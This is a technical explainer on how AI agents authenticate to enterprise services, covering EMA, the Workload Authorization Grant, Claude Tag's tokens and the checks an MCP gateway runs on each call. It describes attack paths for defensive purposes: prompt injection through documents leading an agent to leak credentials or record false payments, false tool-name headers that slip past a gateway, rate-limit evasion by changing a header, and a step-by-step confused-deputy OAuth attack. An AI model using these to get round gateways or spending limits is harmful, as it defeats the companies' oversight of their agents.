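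Published figures on EMA use come mostly from satisfied customers. Cameron Leavenworth, an engineer at the finance company Ramp, says that Ramp provisions 2,000 employees through Okta and that new hires start with Claude already connected. This is good evidence that EMA can work at that scale, but it doesn't show how many companies have tried it or how often the setup fails.

Setup involves three products. Notion has the customer connect the applications in Okta, then turn the feature on in Notion and then in Claude. For the company with eight vendors, that means 24 setup steps instead of 4,000 approvals. If any of the three products doesn't support the feature, its employees go back to approving the connection themselves.

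Anthropic has since added a variant, still in beta, for companies whose identity provider doesn't support EMA. Claude signs the statement itself, confirming that the user is a current member of the company's Claude organisation. According to Atlassian's *Configure enterprise-managed authentication*, administrators can choose between this method and Okta.

With Claude-issued statements, employees don't have to go through a consent screen, but Claude's own settings, rather than the IdP, determine who connects. The statements also don't include the user's groups. A company that uses several AI products could end up with a separate policy in each instead of one central policy.

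### When the central policy is wrong

Suppose an administrator means to let the finance team change invoices through Ledgerly but selects the group for all staff. Under individual approval, each employee outside finance would have to see and approve the request. Under EMA, Ledgerly can get write access for all 500 employees the next time it connects, without anyone seeing a warning.

The accounting service's own permissions may still limit the damage, since its authorization server can grant less access than the IdP allows. An administrator can also turn on a connector for one team first and narrow its permissions for particular roles, as Anthropic's *Authorize MCP connectors for your entire organization* describes. The administrator should test with both someone who should be refused and someone who should get in.

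Losing the consent screen is a real drawback, but it's easy to overestimate how much protection the screen gave. It didn't stop the employee at Vercel from choosing "Allow All". Consent phishing, which depends on employees approving a genuine consent screen, doesn't work where the company has turned off individual approval.

WorkOS points out that vendors used the consent screen to let people choose an account, a workspace and permissions. With EMA, the vendor has to work these out from the ID-JAG, and a bad match can leave one employee with two accounts. The screen also showed employees what the agent could reach, so a company that turns on EMA should tell them some other way, especially if the agent can change or delete their work.

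Administrators can enable both EMA and individual sign-in for the same Claude connector. Claude tries EMA first and, if that fails, asks the employee to sign in individually, so that a fault at the IdP doesn't lock everyone out. Anthropic's guide doesn't specify whether a refusal by the IdP also counts as a failure. If it does, an employee whom the policy excludes might still get a sign-in prompt. Administrators can prevent this by requiring the connector to use the IdP, but employees would then lose access during an IdP outage.

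Removing an employee is simpler than under individual approval, but it doesn't always end access at once. The IdP can only refuse to issue new ID-JAGs, and an access token that a vendor has already issued keeps working until it expires or the vendor cancels it. The extension's documentation is therefore wrong to describe revocation at the IdP as "taking effect immediately across all MCP clients". With one-hour tokens, a departing employee's agent could keep reading invoices for up to an hour, and the access token in the draft's example lasts 24 hours. Notion tells administrators who need to stop someone at once to disconnect that person in Notion itself.

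### Connections that the policy doesn't reach

A company can require Claude to use the IdP for its Atlassian connector, but employees may still connect Claude to other services. According to Anthropic's guide, they can add personal connectors in addition to those their employer provides. The setting also applies only to Claude, so it does not affect another assistant that asks Atlassian for access through the ordinary consent screen.

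EMA also has no effect on an MCP server that requires no authentication, because Claude presents an ID-JAG only after a 401 response. An agent using a copied API key bypasses the IdP as well.

EMA probably wouldn't have prevented the Vercel breach either, because no administrator had a reason to include Context.ai's consumer product in a policy. To find connections that staff have already approved, a company has to check the records of Google and its other services, since the IdP may have no record of them.

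## How can an agent prove its own identity without being registered?

Enterprise-Managed Authorization (EMA) begins with an employee signing in, so it can't help an agent that works without that sign-in. Suppose the company has two agents hosted on an outside agent platform. One matches payments to invoices every night, when nobody is there to sign in. The other looks for duplicate invoices in a chat channel where a dozen people give it instructions. Each acts on its own behalf, meaning it uses permissions the company gave it, not those of a particular employee.

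OAuth's client credentials grant has long let software get a token without involving a user. The client proves its identity to the authorization server with its own secret or key. But somebody has to register the client and set up its credential first, and people tend not to do this for agents.

### Many agents behind one credential

The platform's client ID identifies the product, not the two agents running in it. Even if the platform signs its token requests, the accounting service can't distinguish the payment matcher's requests from the duplicate checker's.

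Shared API keys are no better, and neither are shared service accounts, which companies create for software instead of people. *Workload Authorization Grant*, an IETF draft (Carleton, 2026), convincingly explains why companies share them anyway. An agent may last for weeks or months, but the employee who creates it usually has no authority to issue credentials for the services it will call. The company therefore issues one credential for the whole installation, and every new agent uses it.

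This credential needs every permission that any of the agents needs. If the payment matcher has to record payments, the duplicate checker can record them too, although it only has to read invoices. When a payment is recorded against the wrong invoice, the accounting service's log shows only the shared account. Someone can compare the time with the platform's own logs, but that won't identify the agent if both were active in the same minute.

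Zenity, which sells security software for agents, describes this problem in Claude Tag, Anthropic's agent for Slack channels. Connected systems record Claude's actions under Claude's service account, and only Anthropic's log links each task to the employee who asked for it.

### Agents as workloads

A workload is a piece of running software, such as a billing service or a nightly backup. Workloads needed their own identities long before AI agents did, and for years companies gave them secrets to prove those identities. According to the IETF's *Workload Identity* (2025), these secrets have to be delivered and replaced, and anyone who steals one can impersonate the workload. Alternatively, the platform that runs the workload can sign a statement identifying it. The platform has a record of which program it started, so it doesn't need to give the program a secret first.

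InfoQ's *Eliminating Long-Lived Credentials in GCP with Workload Identity Federation* describes this approach across more than 120 Google Cloud projects. Instead of managing stored keys, administrators configured once which outside issuer to trust, with conditions on the workload's attributes. This is good evidence that the method works at scale. But Carleton points out that each cloud provider has its own rules for such statements, and that nobody had applied the method between agent platforms and ordinary business software.

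Kasselman and colleagues treat an agent as one more workload. They want each agent to have exactly one identifier, which stays the same for as long as that identity exists. The most established format comes from SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone), a set of open specifications for workload identity. The payment matcher's SPIFFE identifier might be:

`spiffe://company.example/finance/payment-matcher`

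The part after the two slashes, `company.example`, is the trust domain, within which the identifier is unique. WIMSE (Workload Identity in Multi-System Environments), an IETF working group, is developing a more general format that includes SPIFFE's. The group has also taken up Kasselman and colleagues' framework, according to Flanagan (2026), in *Do We Need New Protocols, or Better Architecture?*

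Any program can send this identifier, so the agent also needs a credential that proves the identifier belongs to it. Kasselman and colleagues describe how it gets one:

1. When the agent starts, a provisioning service collects evidence about it, such as where it runs, which software it runs and how that software is configured.
2. The service compares the evidence with the company's policy.
3. If the agent passes, the service issues a short-lived credential that ties the agent's identifier to a cryptographic key.
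4. Before the credential expires, the service issues a new one, and can check the agent again first.

The framework doesn't require any particular evidence. One company may rely on a special chip in the machine, while another accepts the platform's own description of the agent, so two credentials in the same format can deserve different levels of trust.

The workload approach avoids registering every agent, but someone still has to register the issuer. A service that receives the credential can look up the issuer's public key automatically, but the key doesn't establish whether the issuer can be trusted. *WIMSE Headless JWT Authentication* (2025) calls this "a registration problem".

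Kasselman and colleagues forbid giving credentials to the language model, because a malicious instruction in a document could cause the model to reveal them. The software around the model holds them instead. Claude Tag works this way, with a proxy that adds the credential to each request after it leaves the model's environment. This protects the credential but doesn't stop a document from misleading the agent. If a forged invoice leads the payment matcher to record a false payment, the request still carries valid proof of the agent's identity.

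### Which proofs survive a gateway

Some credentials are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who holds them, so the attackers who stole Drift's tokens could use them. Others require proof of possession, which means the sender must also show that it holds a private key. The key never leaves the sender, so someone who copies the credential from a log can't use it. *WIMSE Workload Credentials* (Campbell, Salowey and colleagues, 2026) requires proof of possession for every credential it defines.

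The methods differ in what they prove, and in whether the proof still reaches the service when a gateway ends the agent's encrypted (TLS) connection:

| Method | What a successful check shows | Behind a gateway that ends TLS |
|---|---|---|
| Short-lived bearer token | The issuer recently vouched for this agent, though the sender may have stolen the token | Survives, but the gateway could reuse the token |
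| Mutual TLS | The other end of the connection holds the agent's key | Stops at the gateway |
| WIMSE proof token | The holder of the agent's key made this proof for this service | Survives if the gateway forwards it |
| Signed HTTP request | The holder of the agent's key sent the signed parts, and nobody has changed them | Survives if the gateway leaves the signed parts alone |
| Client attestation | A trusted party vouched for this copy of the client, which holds a matching key | Survives on the way to the authorization server, but doesn't cover later calls |

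In ordinary TLS, only the server presents a certificate. In mutual TLS, the agent presents one too, and each side proves that it holds the private key matching its certificate. Mutual TLS suits a private network where programs connect directly to one another. A gateway can check the agent's certificate and pass its identifier in a header to the service behind it, but the service then has to trust the gateway for the agent's identity.

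With a WIMSE proof token, the agent sends two tokens in the request's headers. The first is its credential, which contains its public key. The second is the proof, which the agent creates and signs with its private key. The proof includes the service it is for, an expiry time, a unique ID and a hash of the credential. A thief who copies both tokens can use them until the proof expires, unless the service rejects IDs it has already accepted.

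Signing the HTTP request also protects its contents. The agent signs the method, the path, a digest of the body and its own credential, so the signature no longer matches if someone changes a payment amount in transit. A gateway that shortens the path or removes a field from the body also breaks the signature, even when the change is legitimate. Kasselman and colleagues warn that signing the path doesn't cover the hostname. A signed request to `/payments` on a test system might also work on the live system unless the agent signs the hostname too.

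Client attestation happens earlier, when the client asks for a token. An attester, such as the vendor or the platform, signs a statement containing the public key of one running copy of the client. That copy then signs a proof with its private key, and the authorization server checks both. Attestation is easier on a hosting platform than on an employee's laptop because the platform started the agent and can vouch for it.

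The authorization server may then issue an ordinary bearer token, which gives up much of this protection. To keep the protection, the server has to tie the access token to the client's key. DPoP is one way to do this, and *OAuth Proof of Possession Tokens with HTTP Message Signatures* (Richer and Bormann, 2026) proposes another based on signed requests.

A company that runs both its agents and its services can start with mutual TLS and add signed requests where a gateway stands between them. Proving an agent's identity to an outside accounting service is harder, because the service probably accepts only OAuth access tokens and doesn't recognise the company's trust domain.

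### A WAG token, claim by claim

The Workload Authorization Grant (WAG) lets an agent on an outside platform get an ordinary OAuth access token from a service that has never heard of it. The platform signs a short-lived statement about the agent, and the agent trades this statement for an access token at the service's authorization server. Under Carleton's August draft, the payment matcher's statement might look like this:

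```
{
  "iss": "https://company.agents.platform.example",
  "sub": "wimse://company.agents.platform.example/agent/7f3d9a2e",
  "aud": ["https://auth.accounting.example",
          "https://auth.accounting.example/token"],
  "iat": 1785196800,
  "exp": 1785197100,
  "jti": "5c1e7d90-42ab-4f6e-8d17-b0c95e3a6f24",
  "name": "Payment Matcher",
  "namespace": "company/finance",
  "groups": ["finance"],
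  "roles": ["payment-matcher"],
  "ctx": "channel:C0456789012"
}
```

The draft requires the first six claims:

- `iss` is the issuer. The platform has a separate one for each customer, and the authorization server uses it to find the right public key.
- `sub` is the agent's identifier. It stays the same if someone renames the agent, and the platform must never give it to another agent. The MCP server must compare the whole value and never base permissions on part of it.
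- `aud` is the authorization server that should accept the statement. The draft recommends listing both the server's name and its token address, and the server must accept either.
- `iat`, `exp` and `jti` work as they do in an ID-JAG, and this statement also lasts five minutes.

The remaining claims are properties, which describe the agent. `name` is a human-readable label that can change, so no service should base permissions on it. `namespace`, `groups` and `roles` place the agent within the company, and `ctx` identifies the channel or other setting where it works.

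The agent sends the statement to the authorization server, shown here without the usual character encoding:

```
POST /token HTTP/1.1
Host: auth.accounting.example
Content-Type: application/x-www-form-urlencoded

resource=https://mcp.accounting.example
&grant_type=urn:ietf:params:oauth:grant-type:jwt-bearer
&assertion=<the signed statement>
```

The request has no client ID because the draft deliberately gives client IDs no role here. In the simplest setup, the server doesn't authenticate the client and relies only on the platform's signature. It then issues its usual kind of access token, without a refresh token. This makes WAG fairly easy for a vendor to adopt, since most of the work is at one endpoint on the authorization server.

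However, the statement is a bearer token, so anyone who steals it could redeem it during those five minutes. The August draft still listed proof of possession as work to be done, with client attestation as one option.

### The first time an agent appears

An administrator must first add the platform's issuer to the accounting service's list of trusted issuers and link it to the company's account. The two sides don't exchange any secrets, because the service fetches the platform's public keys from the issuer's address. The administrator also writes rules that map an agent's properties to permissions.

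After that, the authorization server must not refuse an agent merely because it is new. Carleton's draft forbids any step that would require someone to contact the service before creating an agent. But accepting an agent's identity doesn't oblige the service to give it any access. With suitable rules, three new agents might fare as follows:

| Agent | Stated properties | Permissions at the accounting service |
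|---|---|---|
| Payment matcher | Group `finance`, role `payment-matcher` | Read invoices and record payments |
| Duplicate checker | Group `finance`, role `reader` | Read invoices |
| Party planner | Group `social` | None, because no rule matches |

These rules are only as reliable as the platform's controls. If any employee can create an agent on the platform and put it in the `finance` group, that employee can give it access to the invoices. Whoever can edit an agent's properties then makes the access decision that the accounting service's administrator used to make. Before trusting a platform, an administrator should find out who can create agents and edit their properties.

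### From draft to beta

Carleton, who works for Anthropic, published the first draft of *Workload Authorization Grant* alone on 3 August 2026, called it exploratory and left most sections as placeholders. Version 02 (Carleton and Campbell, 2026) followed on 2 November. Campbell works for the identity vendor Ping Identity, and the other co-authors are from Anthropic's rival OpenAI and two more identity vendors, Okta and Defakto, which makes identity software for agents.

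The November version covers any workload on a hosting platform, with AI agents as the main example. WAG is now a mechanism in its own right, rather than a stricter version of Kasselman and colleagues' framework as it was in August. In the November abstract, permissions depend on the authorization server's own policy, which "may consult" the properties the platform states. This gives the server more control than in the August abstract, which based permissions on those properties. The November abstract also no longer mentions a separate issuer for each customer.

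Version 02 of the WAG draft is still described as exploratory and "does not describe a shipped or committed design". Five weeks later, on 8 December, Anthropic released support for it. Anthropic's *Workload Authorization Grant* (2026) calls WAG an open standard, but the draft has no formal standing at the IETF, and other proposals compete with it. Flanagan discusses two of these, which are both called AAuth but are unrelated to each other.

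*Anthropic tests giving Claude agents their own credentials* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that support for WAG is in public beta for Claude Tag and in private beta for Claude Managed Agents, Anthropic's hosting service for agents. Datadog, which makes monitoring software, and PostHog, which makes product analytics, accept WAG at their MCP servers. Datadog's own agents also run on Claude Managed Agents and use WAG to sign in to the company's MCP server.

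CVS Health uses WAG to connect agents on Claude Managed Agents to its internal MCP servers. The company trusts an issuer instead of registering every agent. It has made this part of its standard architecture, so teams can build agents without an administrator configuring access for each one. This case is easier than most because CVS Health sets the rules for its own MCP servers. An agent that needs access to several outside vendors has to wait for each of them to support WAG.

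### How Claude Tag's tokens differ

In Claude Tag, each Slack channel has its own agent. If someone deletes and recreates a channel, the new agent gets a new identifier. The platform signs tokens that last ten minutes, and the company's systems can accept them in several ways, including by exchanging them for an access token, as WAG describes.

All Claude Tag customers share one issuer, which Carleton's August draft would have forbidden. The customer's ID is in the `sub` claim instead:

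`wimse://identity.anthropic.com/org/<organization>/agent/<agent>`

A token from another customer's agent can therefore have the right issuer, a valid signature, the right audience and a current expiry time. Anthropic tells customers to also check that `sub` contains their own organization's ID, and warns that the usual software libraries don't do this automatically. If an administrator forgets this check, another organization's Claude agent could get in. When a customer connects a gateway, Anthropic offers a test that checks that the gateway rejects another organization's token. It offers no such test for authorization servers, so administrators should test those themselves.

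The tokens also carry no groups or roles, so the rules in the table above wouldn't work with them. A company can write a rule for its whole organization, for certain Slack channels or for individual agents. Anthropic recommends listing each agent's exact identifier wherever practical. This is the safest choice, but it amounts to registering each agent by hand, which WAG was meant to avoid. It's also awkward because Anthropic's console doesn't show the identifiers, so the administrator has to get them from tokens the company's systems have received or from a cloud provider's logs.

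If the administrator allows the whole organization instead, the rule also covers agents in channels that don't exist yet.

### Registering each agent or trusting the platform

When an administrator registers an agent, someone has to say what it is for and who is responsible for it, and the administrator can reject it before it accesses any data. WAG requires none of this. The August draft has no claim for an owner, and Claude Tag's tokens contain nothing about the person behind a request. An agent that signs in through WAG can therefore still be unregistered, and the accounting service can distinguish it from every other agent without having a record of whom to contact about it.

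The channel ID gives the company a starting point, but a channel may have fifty members. Oasis Security's *Claude Tag* describes an employee who got the channel's access without anyone checking their own permissions. Anyone invited to the channel can therefore use whatever its agent can reach, and this access remains after people stop using the channel. Administrators on Anthropic's Enterprise plans can, however, decide who may use Claude at all. Oasis Security also objects that every agent platform has its own identities and logs, so the company still has no single list of its agents. It sells tools for managing such identities and so has an interest in raising the problem, but a company with agents on four platforms would indeed have to check four places.

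The main argument for trusting the platform is that it requires far fewer registrations. If a company has 2,000 channels with an agent in each, and every agent needs ten services, registering the agents separately takes 20,000 entries, while trusting the platform takes ten, one for each service. An administrator who had to approve 20,000 requests would probably stop reading them carefully, and employees who had to wait would be tempted to reuse an existing key. WAG is clearly better than a shared key because the service can identify each agent and limit it separately.

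The drawback is that every decision now depends on the platform. Someone who stole its signing key could invent an agent, give it whatever properties would get it access, and have the authorization server accept it the first time it connected. Per-agent registration would limit the thief to agents that an administrator had already approved. It wouldn't prevent the theft, though, because a platform that hosts the agents probably holds their keys too. If each customer has a separate issuer with its own key, one stolen key exposes only that customer, whereas a shared issuer's key could expose them all.

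Curity's *AI Agent Access Control* argues that the design of Anthropic's Claude Tag encourages broad, lasting permissions and moves too many access decisions out of a company's own identity systems and into an AI product. Curity, which sells identity software, accepts that an agent working for a whole team can't simply borrow one employee's access. Anthropic's *Agent identity in Claude Tag* gives the concern some support. It reports that the teams that benefit most give Claude generous access, though it reserves broad access in shared channels for low-risk tools.

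Putting the company's identity provider between the platform and the services would answer part of Curity's objection. The agent would show the platform's statement to the identity provider, which would apply the company's policy and issue a statement of its own. Each service would then need to trust only the identity provider, however many agent platforms the company used. The identity provider could also add a new agent to its directory when the agent first presented a statement, so nobody would have to register it in advance. The identity provider would still depend on the platform to identify the agent correctly. Defakto already supports this arrangement, and Okta is building it.

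A company can set different rules for different agents. It could let any agent from a trusted platform search the product documentation, and let those in the finance group read invoices. It could let an agent record payments only after an administrator has found out who is responsible for it and entered its exact identifier. Carleton's August draft allows rules for individual agents, so this works within WAG. The administrator might then review five agents carefully instead of approving 2,000 with little scrutiny.

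## What should a gateway check on every agent call?

Client registration, Enterprise-Managed Authorization (EMA) and the Workload Authorization Grant (WAG) all deal with how an agent gets an access token. An agent gateway can check each use of the token and stop a call before it reaches the service.

Suppose the company now lets Ledgerly, the invoice agent, pay small bills. A finance employee asks it to pay a supplier $420, and Ledgerly calls a payment tool through the gateway. In shortened form, the request looks like this:

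```
POST /mcp HTTP/1.1
Host: gateway.company.example
Authorization: Bearer <access token>
MCP-Protocol-Version: 2026-07-28
Mcp-Method: tools/call
Mcp-Name: pay_invoice

{ "jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 7, "method": "tools/call",
  "params": { "name": "pay_invoice",
    "arguments": { "invoice": "INV-2041", "amount": 420 } } }
```

### Eight decisions about one payment

1. The gateway looks for an access token. If there is none, it answers with status 401. If the token is tied to a key, the gateway also checks the client's proof that it holds the key.

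2. It verifies the token. The issuer must be one the company trusts, the signature must match the key that issuer publishes, the token must still be current, and its audience must be the gateway.

3. It looks up the token's client ID in the company's register. A valid token doesn't settle this, because the company may have blocked Ledgerly after the authorization server issued the token.

4. It checks whether Ledgerly may call `pay_invoice` for this employee. If the token lacks the necessary scope, the answer is 403.

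5. It checks the arguments. The company has set a limit of $500, so $420 is acceptable.

6. It counts the call against a rate limit for this client and user.

7. It obtains a second token, this one for the payment service.

8. It forwards the call with the second token and records the decision. It should record refusals too.

A flood of calls with invalid tokens would never reach the sixth step, so the gateway also needs a cruder limit before the first step. If the gateway can't complete a check, for example because the register is down, it should refuse the call. The flaw in LiteLLM's gateway was a failure to do this.

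Having a gateway doesn't guarantee that these checks happen. Administrators of AgentCore Gateway, a product from Amazon Web Services (AWS), can restrict the audiences, client IDs and scopes it accepts, according to AWS's *Set up inbound authorization for your gateway*. But they can also choose `NONE`, which forwards every call unchecked, or `AUTHENTICATE_ONLY`, which forwards calls from anyone with a valid AWS identity. Both settings leave authorization to something else, such as a separate policy engine or the service behind the gateway. If nobody has set that up, an unregistered agent can get access. AWS lets a company restrict who may create gateways with the `NONE` setting, and most companies probably should.

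### How long the checks take

Verifying a token adds little delay. *Enterprise Identity Integration for AI-Assisted Developer Services* (Chinthareddy, 2025) describes a prototype in which GitHub Copilot, running in VS Code, called an MCP server with tokens from Keycloak. The server offered documentation search, code search and build queries. It ran first on a local machine behind a reverse proxy and later on Amazon's cloud.

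Checking a token took about 5 milliseconds when the server already had Keycloak's public keys, and 25 to 35 when it had to fetch them. A whole tool call took 90 to 120 milliseconds, so the usual 5-millisecond check equaled about 4% to 6% of that time. Chinthareddy averaged "multiple runs" but doesn't say how many. The measurements don't cover token exchange, which can add a request to the authorization server.

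The design gives each role its own tools, so contractors, for example, can search documentation but not code. The article reports no attempts to break these rules, and it omits the code that verifies tokens, so readers can't tell whether the server checked their audience. It is fair evidence that the method works with ordinary products and isn't slow, but it doesn't show how well the method withstands an attack. The most common difficulty was registering the client, especially where the identity provider didn't support Dynamic Client Registration (DCR).

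### Known, unknown and blocked clients

A client can have a valid token and still be missing from the company's register, for example because the authorization server accepts any Client ID Metadata Document (CIMD). A policy for the third to sixth steps therefore needs three outcomes:

```
client = register.find(token.client_id)

if client is BLOCKED:
    refuse with 403 and alert security

else if client is UNKNOWN:
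    if tool is in PUBLIC_TOOLS:
        allow up to 10 calls a minute
    else:
        refuse with 403 and ask an administrator to review the client

else:                                   # KNOWN
    if tool is not in client.tools:            refuse with 403
    if user is not in client.allowed_group:    refuse with 403
    if tool is pay_invoice
       and not (0 < amount <= 500):            refuse with 403
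    allow up to 60 calls a minute
```

The gateway allows Ledgerly's payment. An unknown client acting for the same employee can search public documentation but can't pay anyone, and its first attempt gives the company a record to investigate. A blocked client has no access. The amount needs a lower bound because a rule such as `amount < 500` would also accept a negative payment.

When the gateway refuses a client because of its status, its 403 response shouldn't name a missing scope, since more scope wouldn't help.

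Some products can already make the lookup. A MuleSoft gateway can match the client ID in a token to an application with a contract to use the API, and make the application's name and service level available to the rules. This works only if an administrator has turned on client ID enforcement in the authentication policy that runs first.

A desktop program can still use an approved product's client ID to pass as a known client. For payments, the company could admit only clients that authenticate to the authorization server with a key.

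### Rules for tools and their arguments

In Solo.io's agentgateway, an administrator could write this rule for the payment tool:

```
mcp.tool.name == "pay_invoice"
  && jwt.client_id == "https://ledgerly.example/oauth/client.json"
  && "finance" in jwt.groups
```

According to agentgateway's *MCP authorization*, the gateway lists only the tools the caller is allowed to use. Learn Cloud Native (2026) adds that the gateway applies the same rule again when a call arrives, so a caller can't use a hidden tool by guessing its name. But if nobody writes a rule, agentgateway allows every tool. Its configuration check catches rules with syntax errors, but not rules that permit too much.

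These rules can't check the amount of a payment, because agentgateway makes a tool's arguments available only after the call has finished, for use in the access log. The log could show a $42,000 payment that no ordinary rule could have stopped. To check arguments before the call, a company has to add an external extension called ExtMCP, according to Learn Cloud Native.

AgentCore Gateway can check arguments directly, using rules written in the Cedar policy language. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* gives the example of a refund tool that only a user named John may use, for refunds of "$500 or less". The accompanying rule tests for `amount < 500`, so it would refuse a refund of exactly $500. The mistake is harmless here, but administrators should test the limits they set. The rule also checks that the user is John without checking which software he is using, so any client the gateway admits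 could make the refund in his name.

AWS describes two features of Cedar that suit an allowlist. Cedar denies a call if no rule matches it. A rule that forbids a call also overrides every rule that permits it, so an administrator can block a client without first finding all the permissions people have given it.

Traefik's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* describes another gateway whose rules can read the whole request. Because gateways differ this much, a company that needs a spending limit should ask whether the gateway can enforce the limit before the call goes through.

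A limit on each call doesn't limit the total. The policy above allows 60 payments a minute of up to $500 each, or $30,000 a minute. The payment tool needs a much lower rate limit and a daily maximum. In AgentCore, the tool's input is the only context a rule can use, as AWS explains, so a rule can't check a running total. The payment service is a better place to keep one.

The count also has to be hard to evade. Agentgateway's *CEL expressions* includes a sample that counts requests by the `x-organization` header. If callers can set that header, an agent can change the value and start a new count. Counting by the client and user in the verified token avoids this.

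### What a gateway can learn from the headers

Before July 2026, a Model Context Protocol (MCP) client began with a handshake to state its version and capabilities, and the server could then tie later requests to a session. MCP removed both the handshake and the session. Each request now includes the client's version and capabilities, so any copy of a gateway can check the request without having handled earlier ones.

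A gateway that reads only the headers can extract the protocol version, the method and the tool's name. It can also verify the token, which usually identifies the user and the client. It has to read the body to get the arguments and the client's self-reported name.

An MCP server can also have clients copy a particular argument into a header. For the payment amount, the header might be `Mcp-Param-Amount: 42000`. The argument must be a string, a whole number or a true-or-false value, so the server would have to take the amount in cents or as text. Servers shouldn't do this with passwords or personal data, because every gateway and logging system along the way can read the headers.

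It is less clear how far a gateway can trust these headers. The Model Context Protocol (2026) maintainers wrote in their release post that gateways can "route and authorize on headers directly". But the proposal that added the headers forbids gateways from treating arguments copied into them as trusted input for security decisions, because a malicious client or a manipulated language model may have chosen those arguments.

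An agent could also give a false tool name by putting the harmless `get_invoice` in the header and `pay_invoice` in the body. A gateway that read only the header would let the call through. The Model Context Protocol's transport rules require the MCP server to compare the two names and reject the mismatched request with status 400. An older server may not compare them, so a gateway that relies on headers should refuse requests that use an earlier version of the protocol.

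Headers are therefore good enough for routing and for refusing calls early. But a gateway that allows a payment based only on a header is relying on the server to catch a false header. For payments, the gateway should read the body, which it needs to do anyway to check the amount.

Two other changes in July affect gateways. Tool lists now indicate whether shared caches may store them. A gateway that hides tools from some callers should mark its lists as private, or a cache could give one client another's list. Also, a server that keeps state between calls now gives the client an identifier, such as a payment batch number, which the client sends back as an ordinary argument. A gateway normally can't determine who owns the batch, so the payment server has to check that it belongs to the user in the token.

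### Why the gateway shouldn't forward Ledgerly's token

MCP forbids token passthrough, in which the gateway calls the payment service by forwarding the token it received. This would be the easiest way to make the call, but it works only if the payment service accepts a token meant for the gateway. If it does, Ledgerly could send the same token directly to the payment service and avoid the gateway's spending limit.

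If ten services accept the same tokens, someone who breaks into one can collect tokens there and use them at the other nine. The Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* adds that token passthrough confuses investigations, because the downstream service's logs may attribute a call to something other than the server that forwarded it.

AWS offers passthrough for services hosted on its own agent platform, but recommends it only for testing and for moving existing systems behind a gateway. Its guide to incoming calls rules out passthrough with `AUTHENTICATE_ONLY`, but AWS's *Set up outbound authorization for your gateway* requires that setting for passthrough. The guide to incoming calls is more convincing, because `AUTHENTICATE_ONLY` checks an AWS signature and there is no bearer token to pass on.

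For production, AWS recommends token exchange. The gateway sends Ledgerly's token to the authorization server and asks for a different one:

```
POST /token HTTP/1.1
Host: auth.company.example
Authorization: Basic <the gateway's own credentials>
Content-Type: application/x-www-form-urlencoded

resource=https://payments.company.example
&scope=payments:create
&grant_type=urn:ietf:params:oauth:grant-type:token-exchange
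&subject_token=<the token Ledgerly sent>
&subject_token_type=urn:ietf:params:oauth:token-type:access_token
```

The example omits the usual character encoding. The authorization server checks both the gateway's credentials and Ledgerly's token, decides whether this gateway may make the exchange, and might issue a token with these contents:

```
{
  "iss": "https://auth.company.example",
  "sub": "U019488227",
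  "aud": "https://payments.company.example",
  "scope": "payments:create",
  "exp": 1785196980,
  "act": {
    "sub": "https://gateway.company.example",
    "act": { "sub": "https://ledgerly.example/oauth/client.json" }
  }
}
```

The employee is still the subject, but the audience is now the payment service, and the only permission is to create payments. The `act` field records that the gateway made the call and that Ledgerly called the gateway. Without it, the payment would appear to come directly from the employee.

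Authorization servers record an agent's identity in different ways. Okta, for example, uses a field called `cid`, according to HKU SPACE AI Hub's *Implement on-behalf-of token exchange for multi-tenant agents with Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Gateway*. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) proposes a common format because existing standards don't define a consistent one. Until a common format is standardized, a company should inspect the tokens its own server issues before writing rules that depend on the agent's identity.

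Token exchange is no longer unusual. AWS released it for general use on 30 April 2026 (*Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Identity now supports On-Behalf-Of (OBO) token exchange*, 2026). Oleria's *On-behalf-of identity at machine speed* reports that Uber uses a customized version, exchanging tokens at every step as one agent calls another, which then calls an MCP gateway.

The method requires the payment service to trust the authorization server that issues the new token. An outside vendor usually has its own authorization server, and EMA's ID-JAG was designed for that case. If the vendor supports neither the method nor ID-JAG, the gateway has to store a credential.

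### How a gateway lends out its own authority

Gateways are prone to the confused deputy problem because they often have broad access to the systems behind them and may use it on behalf of a caller that lacks that access.

AgentCore Gateway can call services under its own role, which all services configured this way share. According to AWS, the role's permissions are the "upper bound" on what any authorized caller can do through the gateway. Suppose the role can read documentation and make payments. If the gateway has no rule that separates the two tools, an agent admitted to search documentation can also make a payment. The request would pass the payment service's permission check because the gateway's role is allowed to make payments.

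AWS advises giving the role as few permissions as possible and putting sensitive services behind a separate gateway. Token exchange also helps because it lets the payment service apply its own rules to the employee and the agent.

An attacker can also turn the login process into a confused deputy. The *Security Best Practices* of the Model Context Protocol describe an attack on a gateway that lets clients register themselves but uses a single client ID of its own at an outside service. With the outside accounting service as the target, it would work like this:

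1. An employee connects Ledgerly through the gateway and approves the gateway at the accounting service. The service leaves a cookie in the employee's browser so that it needn't ask again.
2. An attacker registers a client with the gateway, with a redirect URI on the attacker's website, and sends the employee a link that starts a login for it.
3. The employee clicks. The accounting service finds its cookie and the gateway's familiar client ID, skips the consent screen, and sends an authorization code to the gateway.
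4. The gateway redeems that code, creates one of its own for the attacker's client, and sends it to the attacker's website.
5. The attacker trades the gateway's code for a token and can now use the accounting service as the employee.

PKCE doesn't prevent this attack, because the attacker's client started the login and has the verifier. Before contacting the accounting service, the gateway has to ask the employee to approve each new client. Its consent page must name the client, list the permissions and show the redirect URI. The Model Context Protocol specification requires this consent for clients that use DCR, but it is just as necessary for a gateway that accepts any CIMD address.

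### Validate, store or issue

Gateways differ in what they hold, and so in what an attacker gains by taking one over:

| Design | What the service behind it receives | What an attacker could take |
|---|---|---|
| Only validates tokens | The agent's own token | Tokens that pass through, until they expire |
| Stores downstream credentials | A credential the gateway holds | Every stored credential |
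| Acts as the authorization server | Whatever token or key the gateway obtains for that service | The power to issue tokens for any user, plus any stored credentials |

A gateway that only validates tokens is the simplest to run. It must forward the agent's token, so the gateway and the server behind it both accept the same audience. This is reasonable when the gateway is in front of one MCP server and uses that server's address, because the authorization server issued the token for that address. If one audience covers many servers, the design has all the problems of token passthrough.

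A gateway that stores credentials lets agents use services that accept only an API key without handling the key themselves. AgentCore Gateway can do this for API keys and OAuth clients. However, the service may be unable to tell the agents apart. Posta and colleagues describe a version for EMA, in which agentgateway obtains the ID-JAG for clients that don't support the extension. Their sample configuration gives the gateway one fixed client ID at the vendor, so the vendor would record the same client no matter which agent made the call.

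A gateway that acts as the authorization server suits companies whose login systems can't register MCP clients. It can refuse an unknown client before it gets a token. But the company must then implement redirect URIs, consent pages and PKCE correctly itself, and all 119 servers that Zhou and colleagues tested had at least one flaw of this kind.

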